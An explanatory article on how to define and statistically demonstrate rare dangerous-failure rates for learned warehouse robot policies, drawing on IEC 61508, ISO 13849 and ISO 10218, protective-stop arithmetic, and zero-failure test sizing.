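# Demonstrating Rare Dangerous-Failure Rates for Learned Robot Policies

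## Learned robot policies and the failure rates in safety standards

A learned robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings, and often an instruction, into motion. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations, simulated practice or both, instead of programming each movement. The trained policy then controls where the arm goes and when the gripper closes. Such policies can handle objects that nobody listed in advance, which is why companies want them in warehouses and factories. This flexibility also makes their failures hard to foresee, and the failures that could injure someone may be so rare that weeks of testing never produce one. A defensible estimate of how often they occur depends on both statistics and the choice of what to count.

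Suppose a warehouse robot arm picks 120 items an hour from bins and places them in boxes while people work within its reach. A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one pick from a chosen starting condition, which includes the bin, the items, the lighting and where a packer is standing. Most failed trials harm nobody. For example, the gripper may close on air or put the item in the wrong box. A dangerous failure is an outcome that the assessor has defined in advance as able to injure someone, such as the arm driving its gripper into a packer's hand or dropping a heavy tin above someone's foot.

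The two kinds of failure can occur at very different rates. Suppose the arm runs 2,000 hours a year, makes 240,000 picks in that time, and succeeds at 99.9% of them. It then fails 240 times a year. If one in a thousand of those failures is dangerous, the arm has a dangerous failure about once in four years, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. A company with 400 such arms would see nearly two dangerous failures a week. Standards for the protective systems of machines use hourly rates at least a hundred times lower than this arm's.

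### Safety functions and how often they may fail

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system acting correctly when something goes wrong, as opposed to fences or rounded edges. It is divided into safety functions. On the picking arm, one of these is the protective stop, in which a laser scanner detects a person who has come too close and a safety controller halts the arm. Others limit the arm's speed or force, or keep it out of part of the room. The *Safety FAQ* from the Danish arm maker Universal Robots lists more than a dozen, including limits on momentum and stopping distance. The arm stops when it exceeds any of the limits, whichever program was commanding the motion.

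"Dangerous failure" has a narrower meaning for a safety function than for a policy. It means the function has lost its ability to protect, as when a relay welds shut and the arm no longer stops on command. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether a person enters the arm's workspace while the function is failed.

Engineers use two measures for such failures. The average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) applies to a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency. The average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) applies to a function that acts more often or continuously. Packers walk up to the arm many times a shift, so PFH applies to its protective stop. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), divides both measures into four bands called safety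 integrity levels (SIL).

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) | The PFH as picks per dangerous failure, at 120 picks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 12 million to 120 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 120 million to 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 billion to 12 billion |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 12 billion to 120 billion |

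Each band includes its lower end and excludes its upper end. The lower ends of SIL 4, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, are also the lowest targets for a single system. The 2025 draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps these limits on the grounds that they represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

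Machine builders more often work with ISO 13849-1, which has its own scale of performance levels (PL) from a to e.

| PL | PFH | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d and SIL 2 cover the same range of rates, though engineers derive them by different methods. The picking arm in the earlier example, at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, would fail to meet even PL a.

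### What ISO 10218 requires of a robot

The standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, reissued in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. In Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), warehousing counts as an industrial environment, and a "robot application" includes the task program along with the arm, its gripper and the workpieces. The picking arm is therefore in scope, and the policy presumably replaces the task program. Robots in homes and service robots in places open to the public are out of scope.

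The 2011 edition had one rule for all robots. As Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, describe it, safety functions had to reach PL d with a "category 3" architecture, or SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1. Both amount, roughly, to redundancy: a single fault must not disable the function. The new edition goes function by function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives these defaults from Part 2:

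| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function (the arm moves only while an operator holds a switch) | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lower level because it is a backup that works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button, whereas people near the arm rely on the protective stop all day. A designer can depart from a default by carrying out a fuller risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative, but ISO's own table of contents marks it as normative, which makes it part of the requirements.

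The requirements are lower for very weak robots. An arm belongs to Class I, where PL b or SIL 1 is enough, if its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less and it cannot move faster than 250 mm/s or exert more than 50 newtons. Most warehouse arms are too heavy or too fast to qualify.

The new edition also reportedly lets a manufacturer use a SIL 2 or PL d function without a second channel if its PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two employees of an automation supplier, gave this figure a year before the standard was published, when the text could still have changed. The figure seems to have stayed in, because Ferraro and colleagues, who work at the Italian workplace insurance institute INAIL, report it from the final draft. An Analog Devices engineer who sat on the committee also defended it in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial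 Robot Safety Standard* after the standard was published. These are all secondary accounts, so anyone designing to the figure would need the exact wording from clause 5.3.3 of Part 1.

Engineers calculate a dangerous-failure rate such as 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from the failure records of components and the way the components are connected. They do not run a robot for the 2.3 million hours that, on average, separate two failures at this rate. A single channel reaches this rate if its mean time to dangerous failure is 62 years and its self-tests catch 90% of dangerous faults. Sixty-two years is about 543,000 hours, so dangerous faults arise at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the test circuit never failed, a tenth of these faults would go undetected, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The tabulated value is higher mainly because the test circuit can fail too.

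The old rule is still more common in practice. The European Commission did not list the new edition in the EU's Official Journal until 7 September 2026. The listing gives machines built to that edition a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Directive. Universal Robots' current arms are certified to the 2011 edition, and the company plans to certify to the new one in January 2027.

### Why a policy does not have a SIL

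All these levels belong to safety functions. The program that performs the task has none, and the reason goes deeper than scope.

A random hardware failure happens when a part breaks or wears out. A systematic failure comes from the design, such as a wrong specification or a case the programmer forgot, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 gives numerical treatment mainly to the random kind. For systematic failures, IEC concedes that the probability "cannot in general be quantified". It instead allows a developer to claim the target rate after meeting all the standard's requirements, which cover specification, review, testing and independent assessment and grow stricter with the SIL. (Part 7 has an annex on when operating experience or statistical tests can count as evidence, under demanding conditions.)

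A policy has no parts that wear out. When it drives the gripper into a hand, the fault lies in the training data, the network or how engineers posed the task, and the failure would tend to recur in the same scene. In the standards' terms, every such failure is systematic. Redundancy helps little because two copies of one policy will usually fail on the same scene. The Analog Devices engineer made a related complaint about the 2011 rule, saying that systematic failures are a bigger worry than random ones in complex technology.

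A policy's failure rate is still meaningful even though the underlying fault does not change, because the scenes arrive at random. The rate is how often the policy meets a scene it mishandles. It depends on the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of situations the robot will meet in use. Moving the arm to a warehouse with more glassware and more visitors changes the rate, even though the policy is the same.

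Even if an assessor could establish that the policy has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the SIL 2 band, the policy would not be a SIL 2 system, because its developers did not follow the SIL 2 requirements. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an assessor may not credit an ordinary control system with a dangerous-failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour unless its developers treat it as safety-related and meet the standard. A dangerous failure of the policy is also a different kind of event from a failed protective stop, because it is itself a motion that can injure someone, while a failed stop harms no one until someone needs it.

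For an arm behind a locked fence, the policy arguably needs no failure rate of its own, because the safety functions are meant to protect people whatever the program does. This argument is much less convincing for an arm that shares its space with people. Speed and force limits do not prevent a tin from slipping out of the gripper, or a blade from being carried past a packer's face at a permitted speed. ISO itself contrasts handling a small hot metal bolt with handling a large box of paper tissues, and with a learned policy the installer no longer fixes the grip and path beforehand. Some of the risk therefore rests on the policy, and how much depends on how the target failure rate is divided between the policy and the protective stop.

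The SIL bands are a reasonable benchmark for that share. They reflect what engineers expect of systems that protect people from machines, and their units also apply to a policy. Comparing a policy with them gives a sense of scale but does not show that the policy conforms to any standard.

### IEC 61508 edition 3 and AI software

The second edition, from 2010, is still in force in December 2026. Voting on the final draft of Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition remains in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, expects it in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

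The new edition's scope mentions artificial intelligence through three software technology classes. The drafts refer to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that defines the classes roughly as follows. Developers can build and check class I software under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II software, but known additional methods can cover what they lack. For class III software, no adequate set of methods is known.

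The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies to class I on its own, and to class II in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III comes up only in a note that a SIL can apply to hardware that runs software of any class. BSI, the British standards body, posted the scope of the draft of Part 3, on software, for comment, but the clause on classes II and III is missing its verb, so it is unclear whether the draft covers them.

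A large network that maps camera images to arm motion would be hard to fit into class I, and assessors will probably argue about whether it belongs in class II or III. The classification matters most where a learned component performs a safety function, such as recognising people and triggering the protective stop. A policy that only picks items performs no safety function, so its class alone would not give it a SIL.

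### A failure rate and confidence in a bound on it

The SIL and PL tables list failure rates but not how confident anyone is in them. An assessor has to judge a learned policy largely by watching it work, so the assessment needs to separate the failure rate from the confidence in it.

The failure rate is how often the arm would fail dangerously in its warehouse over the long run, and nobody observes it directly. Suppose the rate is one per 1,000 hours, which is terrible, and that failures arrive independently at a steady rate. A 100-hour test will still show no dangerous failures about 90% of the time, so passing it hardly distinguishes this arm from one that is ten thousand times safer.

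A 3,000-hour test gives stronger evidence, because the same arm would complete it without a dangerous failure only about 5% of the time. An assessor who observes no dangerous failures in 3,000 hours can therefore report an upper confidence bound of one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if the test were repeated many times, bounds computed this way would fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of the tests.

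The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular arm's failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. The same 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure give a bound of about 0.8 dangerous failures per 1,000 hours at 90% confidence and about 1.5 at 99%, so a statement that a policy fails "less than once in a million hours" is incomplete without a confidence level.

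## Defining a dangerous failure and setting the rate to be shown

Before trials begin, the assessor has to decide which events are dangerous, what measure of exposure to divide their number by, which conditions the rate applies to, and who judges each trial. Any of these choices can change the rate by a factor of ten or more, so an assessor who makes them after seeing the data can reach almost any result.

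### The event

An injury is the most direct event to count, but nobody can deliberately injure packers in a test, and the count depends heavily on how severe an injury must be to be included. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims in twenty years of state insurance records. About 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work, which leaves 159 more serious claims. A fifth of all the claims came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and these provide little information about how the robot moved. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used US severe-injury reports and found 77 accidents in eight years. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

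An assessor can instead count events that can directly cause injury. For contact with a person, ISO 10218-2 provides a threshold. As IBF Solutions explains, the standard distinguishes clamping, where the person cannot move away, from a passing knock, and it limits pressure as well as force because a sharp edge can injure with little force. Tests can use a sensor in place of a person's hand. Dropped loads need a different threshold, based on the item's weight and where it lands. Falls matter for robots that balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, covers falls and hardware failures as well as collisions.

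For the warehouse picking arm, the assessor might define three dangerous failures:

- **Strike:** the gripper or its load touches a person, or a sensor standing in for one, above the ISO limits.
- **Drop:** an item heavier than 1 kg leaves the gripper anywhere except over the bin or the box.
- **Hazardous handover:** the arm presents a hot or sharp item to someone within reach.

### Failure labels in robot benchmarks

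Published test results seldom use definitions like these. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a simulated test suite for pick-and-place robots, gives each failed trial one of four labels. Each label can cover both harmless and dangerous outcomes, as the invented cases in the last two columns show.

| Label | Meaning in ROBOGATE | Harmless case | Dangerous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp | The gripper closes without touching the object | It closes on air | It closes on a packer's finger |
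| Lost grip | The object falls during transport | A sponge falls onto the table | A 2 kg tin falls on a foot |
| Collision | The arm touches anything except the target object | It brushes a cardboard divider | It hits a packer's head |
| Timeout | 15 seconds pass without completion | The arm hovers over the bin | The arm pins a hand against the bin |

Kim ran 20,000 simulated trials of a Franka arm using a conventional scripted program, and the arm failed 10,283 times. Timeouts made up 38.1% of the failures, lost grips 26.6%, collisions 20.4% and missed grasps 14.9%. These shares don't give a dangerous-failure rate, because Kim varied friction, weight, obstacles and other conditions but not the position of a person. To pass ROBOGATE's test, a policy must have no collisions, but it may drop the object in up to 3% of trials. At 120 picks an hour, that allows 3.6 drops an hour, which may be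 acceptable for sponges but not for tins carried above people's feet.

Success rates do not distinguish safe policies from dangerous ones either. Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. All seven failed in all 68 scenarios. A fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 missed every grasp but never collided, while SmolVLA collided in 66 of the scenarios.

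A successful trial can also be dangerous. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore records task success and safety separately, classifying trials as safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. In *SafeStage* (2026), 23.90% of all trials completed the task but broke a safety requirement, and these made up 70.84% of the successes. In *SafeManip* (2026), successful trials had violations in 0.7% to 4.1% of safety-relevant situations, and the rate was roughly 1.7 to 7 times higher in failed trials. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also found more violations in failed trials, and confirmed that policies were not earning good safety scores by standing still.

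Many of these violations could not injure anyone, but the results still show that the earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour for the picking arm was incomplete, because it included only failed picks. Successful picks outnumber failed ones by 999 to 1. If one successful pick in a million is dangerous, the arm's rate doubles.

### Exposure and the operational profile

Safety standards state failure rates per hour, but a picking arm is easier to test per pick. At 120 picks an hour, the assessor divides the hourly rate by 120, so 10⁻⁷ per hour becomes about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pick.

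| Dangerous failures per hour | Per pick | One arm, 2,000 hours a year | 400 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | one in 5 years | 80 a year |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | one in 50 years | 8 a year |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | one in 500 years | 0.8 a year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one in 5,000 years | one in 12.5 years |

The conversion holds only at the stated speed. If the company doubles the pace to 240 picks an hour and the risk per pick stays the same, the hourly rate doubles. The assessor must also specify which hours count. If someone is within reach a tenth of the time, an arm with 10⁻⁷ strikes per operating hour has 10⁻⁶ strikes per hour of human presence.

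The operational profile can matter more than the unit. Suppose that a packer's hand is in the bin during one pick in 1,000, and that the policy fails dangerously in one in a million of those picks and one in a billion of the rest. The two situations contribute about equally to a total of 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per pick, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At a busier site, where a hand is in the bin during one pick in 100, the same policy has 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Kim's task success rates varied similarly, with the scripted program succeeding in 33.3% of trials spread evenly over the full range of conditions and in 63.9% of trials from a narrower range.

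The profile should be a written document that gives frequencies for item types and weights, lighting, and where people stand and reach. Site video or a few weeks of logs can supply most of these. The frequency of rare situations, such as a child visiting the warehouse, will be partly guesswork, and the assessor should record it as such.

### Who judges the outcome

A person or a program has to decide whether each trial contained a dangerous failure. The policy's developer benefits from a pass, so the assessor should write the rules beforehand and give borderline cases to people with no stake in the result. These decisions can take a lot of judgement. In the Ohio study, three reviewers independently rated each of 2,399 possible robot claims on a five-point scale and discussed the uncertain ones, and fewer than half of the claims remained.

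A judge that misses failures makes the policy look safer than it is. If a camera system catches 90% of strikes of every type, the assessor can correct for the misses by dividing the upper confidence bound by 0.9. A possible blind spot is harder to correct for. If there is a 5% chance that the camera cannot see strikes behind the bin at all, more trials with the same camera will never reduce that 5%. In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight similarly found that testing software with an imperfect judge can still support very low failure rates, but not always at as high a confidence level as the assessor wants, unless the assessor makes very strong assumptions about what the judge misses. Adding a different kind of detector, such as a force sensor in the gripper, may therefore help more than a longer test.

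### A tolerable rate from workplace injury figures

One way to set the rate is to start from the risks that workers already face. The best-known limits were published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest risk of death that any large group of workers should face, and describes a risk of 1 in a million a year as "broadly acceptable". Between the two, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

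The upper limit is lenient. According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, HSE chose it because it roughly matched the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE wrote that such limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. Current injury statistics provide a stricter comparison. In the table below, the US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) and *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), and the British death rate comes from HSE (2026). The last column assumes 2,000 working hours a year.

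| Benchmark | Annual rate | Per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries, US warehousing and storage, 2025 | 4.4 per 100 workers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Injuries and illnesses with days off work, US private industry, 2025 | 0.8 per 100 workers | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| HSE's upper limit for deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Deaths at work, US, 2024 | 3.3 per 100,000 workers | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Deaths at work, Great Britain, 2025/26 | 0.37 per 100,000 workers | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
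| HSE's broadly acceptable level for deaths | 1 in a million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These are rates of harm, and only some dangerous failures harm anyone. Suppose the company decides that the arm may add at most 1% to the US rate of cases with days off work. That 1% is 4 × 10⁻⁸ cases per hour. If two in five dangerous failures would cause such a case, the arm may have at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is the lower end of the SIL 2 band.

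The company should then check the risk of death. If one dangerous failure in 100 were fatal, a packer who spent 2,000 hours a year beside the arm would face a risk of 2 in a million a year. That is twice HSE's broadly acceptable level and 1/500 of its upper limit. The 1%, the two in five and the one in 100 are assumptions the company would have to defend. A packer within reach of three arms faces three times the risk, so each arm could have only a third of the allowed risk.

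HSE says its figures are guidelines that public concern can outweigh. The British public's annual risk of death from gas in the late 1990s was below 1 in a million, yet HSE enforced the rules firmly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks. An injury caused by a learned policy might provoke a similar reaction.

For machinery, IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024) describes a more formal method that combines the severity of harm, how often people are exposed, their chance of avoiding harm and a tolerable limit for each severity.

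### Sharing the target with a protective stop

The policy does not have to meet the whole target alone if a protective stop can catch its failures. The *hazardous event rate* is the rate of dangerous events that still occur with the safety function in place. For a safety function that rarely has to act, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces an explanation from the IEC, gives a simple product:

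hazardous event rate = demand rate × PFD

Suppose an arm runs round the clock, and once a year its policy moves towards a person in such a way that only the protective stop prevents a strike. One demand in 8,760 hours is 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, the hazardous event rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet a target of 10⁻⁷, the assessor therefore needs an upper confidence bound near 10⁻⁴ per hour on the policy's demands, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per pick. This is a thousand times less demanding than showing 10⁻⁷ for the policy alone. (An arm that runs only 2,000 hours a year could make one such demand every five years.)

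Sharing the target also keeps the policy's claimed rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest rate IEC 61508 lets an ordinary control system claim. According to Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To…*, the developer must also demonstrate the claimed rate, identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep the control system separate from the safety functions. The failure modes of a large neural network will be difficult to identify.

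The product is valid only if the stop covers the failure in question, acts in time and fails independently of the policy. A laser scanner that detects legs may miss a hand reaching over the bin. If detection and braking take 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels up to 30 cm before it stops, so the scanner must react while the person is still more than 30 cm away.

The stop's failures can easily be correlated with the policy's. If the policy and the person detector share a camera, glare can cause both to fail at once. The policy might also swing the robot towards someone while holding a large box in front of the scanner. If 1% of the policy's demands on the stop occur in scenes that also blind the scanner, the stop fails in about 1.1% of demands instead of 0.1%, and the hazardous event rate rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Testing the stop by itself would not reveal this, so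 some trials need to run the policy and the stop together.

### When demands are frequent

Multiplying the two numbers gives absurd results when the stop has to act often. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, considers a safety function that fails dangerously once in 25 years and gets a test every year. On average it spends half a year in a failed state before a test finds the fault, so its PFD is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the product gives an accident every 500 years. With 100 demands a year, it gives two accidents a year from a function that fails only once in 25 years. King uses a formula that avoids this:

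H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here H is the hazardous event rate, λ the function's dangerous-failure rate, D the demand rate and T the time between tests. H is close to the simple product when demands are rare and levels off at λ when they are frequent. For a single-channel function, λ is roughly the PFH.

The stop in the earlier example has a PFD of 10⁻³, which with yearly tests corresponds to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. At one demand a year, King's formula gives 9 × 10⁻⁸ hazardous events per hour, slightly below the simple product. At one demand a day, it gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the product gives 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* puts the changeover between PFD and PFH at about one demand in 10,000 hours, which is the 10⁻⁴ per hour just set for the policy. If the policy's rate is much higher, the simple product no longer works for the stop.

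More frequent testing of the stop can extend that range, but many tests may be needed. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) works through a gas-flare example. As demands rose from 2 to 20 a year, the required PFD fell from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, while the required PFH did not change. The function then needed 36 tests a year.

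The picking arm's protective stop acts many times a shift, so PFH is the measure that applies to it. A single-channel stop at the reported ISO limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would miss the 10⁻⁷ target. The company could install a better stop, or it could argue that the policy usually avoids people even when the stop has failed. King's method allows credit for protection that still works after the safety function fails. If the policy strikes someone during no more than one in five such outages, the hazardous event rate is below 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If each outage goes unnoticed for 200 hours, this means about one strike per 1,000 hours of running without a working stop. The assessor would have to measure that rate with the stop switched off and dummies in place of packers.

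### Dangerous failures that no stop prevents

The most serious objection to sharing the target is that some dangerous failures, such as dropped loads and hazardous handovers, never trigger the protective stop. Stopping may even cause a drop if it cuts power to the gripper. IBF Solutions notes that the new ISO 10218 calls for a normal stop that does not unintentionally release the load. Across US workplaces in 2024, propelled, falling or suspended objects killed 357 workers, while running powered equipment killed 213.

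For these failures, the full target applies to the policy unless something else reduces the risk. If a person's foot is under the arm's path for one drop in 100, and drops are no more likely when somebody is there, the policy may have 10⁻⁵ drops per hour. A tray under the path would allow a still higher rate. When a hot item is placed directly in a packer's hand, there may be no such reduction in risk.

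| Dangerous failure | What reduces the risk | Policy's target per hour | Per pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, with rare demands on the stop | Protective stop that fails once in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Drop of an item over 1 kg | A foot is underneath for one drop in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hazardous handover | Nothing | 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Each row allows 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. If that limit is meant to cover all three failures together, the assessor can divide each target by three or give a larger share to the failure that is hardest to test.

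Hazardous handovers have by far the strictest target, but the company can relax it by keeping hot and sharp items out of the bins. If such items still appeared in one pick in 10,000, the policy could mishandle one in 120,000 of them and meet the 10⁻⁷ target.

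## How many failure-free trials or hours are needed

Suppose an assessor runs n trials, the policy has the same probability p of a dangerous failure in each, and the trials are independent, which takes some arranging with physical robots. The policy gets through one trial without a dangerous failure with probability 1 − p, and through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants n to be large enough that a policy right at the limit would rarely manage this. If α is the largest acceptable chance of such a lucky pass, the requirement is

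(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) that the rate is below one dangerous failure in 1,000 picks, the assessor needs 2,995 picks without a dangerous failure.

The same inequality gives the upper confidence bound after n clean trials, which is 1 − α^(1/n). For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is close to ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". At 99%, the factor is ln 100, or about 4.6. The approximation is conservative, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) point out in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*. For 20 clean trials it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

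Fifty trials without a dangerous failure give an upper bound of 5.8% on the dangerous-failure rate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that robotics researchers commonly judge a policy on fewer than 50 trials. That may be enough to tell a good policy from a poor one, but it provides almost no evidence about dangerous failures. At 120 picks an hour, a rate of 5.8% per pick would mean about seven dangerous failures an hour.

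### From trials to hours

If a robot makes K picks an hour, the chance of no dangerous failure in T hours is (1 − p)^(KT). When p is small this is almost equal to e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the hourly rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use this step for software that processes a stream of inputs. The number of failures then follows a Poisson distribution, and the required test time is

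T ≥ ln(1/α) / λ

The table applies this formula to the rates that matter for the picking arm. A robot-year here means 8,760 hours of continuous operation.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Clean hours, 95% confidence | Robot-years | Picks at 120 an hour | Clean hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 | 3.6 million | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 36 million | 460,000 |
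| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 | 360 million | 4.6 million |
| 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 million | 772 | 810 million | 10.4 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 | 3.6 billion | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 | 36 billion | 460 million |

The target of 10⁻⁴ strikes per hour, which relies on a protective stop, is feasible to demonstrate. Ten arms running round the clock would need 125 days without a strike. For the target of 10⁻⁵ drops per hour, the company would need a hundred arms running for the same 125 days without a drop. For the target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous handovers per hour, all 400 of the company's arms, each running 2,000 hours a year, would need 37 years without a hazardous handover. RAND's mileage figures for automated vehicles are calculated the same way.

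IEC 61508 has nearly identical numbers in its annex on statistical evidence. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table, which asks for 30 million failure-free hours for SIL 2 and 300 million for SIL 3 at 95% confidence. The standard thus expects the history to support the lower end of each band. (The SIL 1 entry at 99% confidence is 460,000 hours, apparently a misprint for 4.6 million.)

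The lower bound on mean time to failure depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. After a failure-free test of length T, the bound is 0.33T at 95% confidence, 0.22T at 99% and 1.44T at 50%, according to *Zero Failure Calculations*, a help page from the engineering software company PTC. Engineers often use the 50% figure as a best estimate, although PTC warns that "we are not really 50% confident of anything". A supplier who quotes the 50% figure reports a mean time to failure more than four times the 95% bound from the same test.

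If the assessor wants 95% confidence that the strike, drop and handover limits all hold, each limit needs a longer test than it would alone. The simplest method is to allow each bound a third of the 5% error. This raises the factor from 3.00 to ln 60, or 4.09, and makes each test 37% longer.

### Testing only where the failure is possible

Restricting the test to situations where the failure could occur saves far more time than any adjustment to the confidence level. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that showing a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per run by sampling takes 3 billion failure-free runs. If an automated solver proves that only one input in 1,000 could cause a failure, 3 million failure-free runs on those inputs are enough, and if only one in a million could, 3,000 are enough.

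Their software obtains such proofs for small programs that use integer arithmetic, but nobody can expect them for a large network that turns camera images into arm motion. Sometimes the definition of the failure reduces the number of trials needed. A hazardous handover requires a hot or sharp item. If such items appear in one pick in 10,000, the policy is allowed to mishandle at most one in 120,000 of them, as calculated earlier. The assessor can show this with 360,000 failure-free picks of hot and sharp items, which take 3,000 hours, instead of 3.6 billion ordinary picks. The result depends on the one-in-10,000 frequency, so a site that handles more knives needs a new calculation.

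### The chance that a good policy passes

Butler and Finelli distinguish consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a system that misses its target, from producer's risk, the chance of rejecting one that meets it. The formulas so far limit only consumer's risk, so a zero-failure test that keeps it at 5% can still have a very high producer's risk.

A policy whose true dangerous-failure rate is half the limit λ will have 1.5 dangerous failures on average in a test of 3/λ hours, so it passes a zero-failure test with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%. The chance of passing is 74% if the true rate is a tenth of the limit, and it reaches 90% at about a thirtieth. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unacceptable, and a developer who plans a zero-failure test needs a policy whose true rate is far below the limit to be likely to pass.

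The assessor can reduce the producer's risk by allowing a few failures in a longer test. After k failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is α. For one failure at 95% confidence, the bound satisfies e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, where m is the expected number of failures at that rate. This gives m = 4.74, compared with 3.00 for a failure-free test.

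| Failures allowed | Factor at 95% | Hours to show 10⁻⁷ per hour | Chance of passing, policy twice as good | Chance of passing, policy ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63 million | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 78 million | 46% | 99% |

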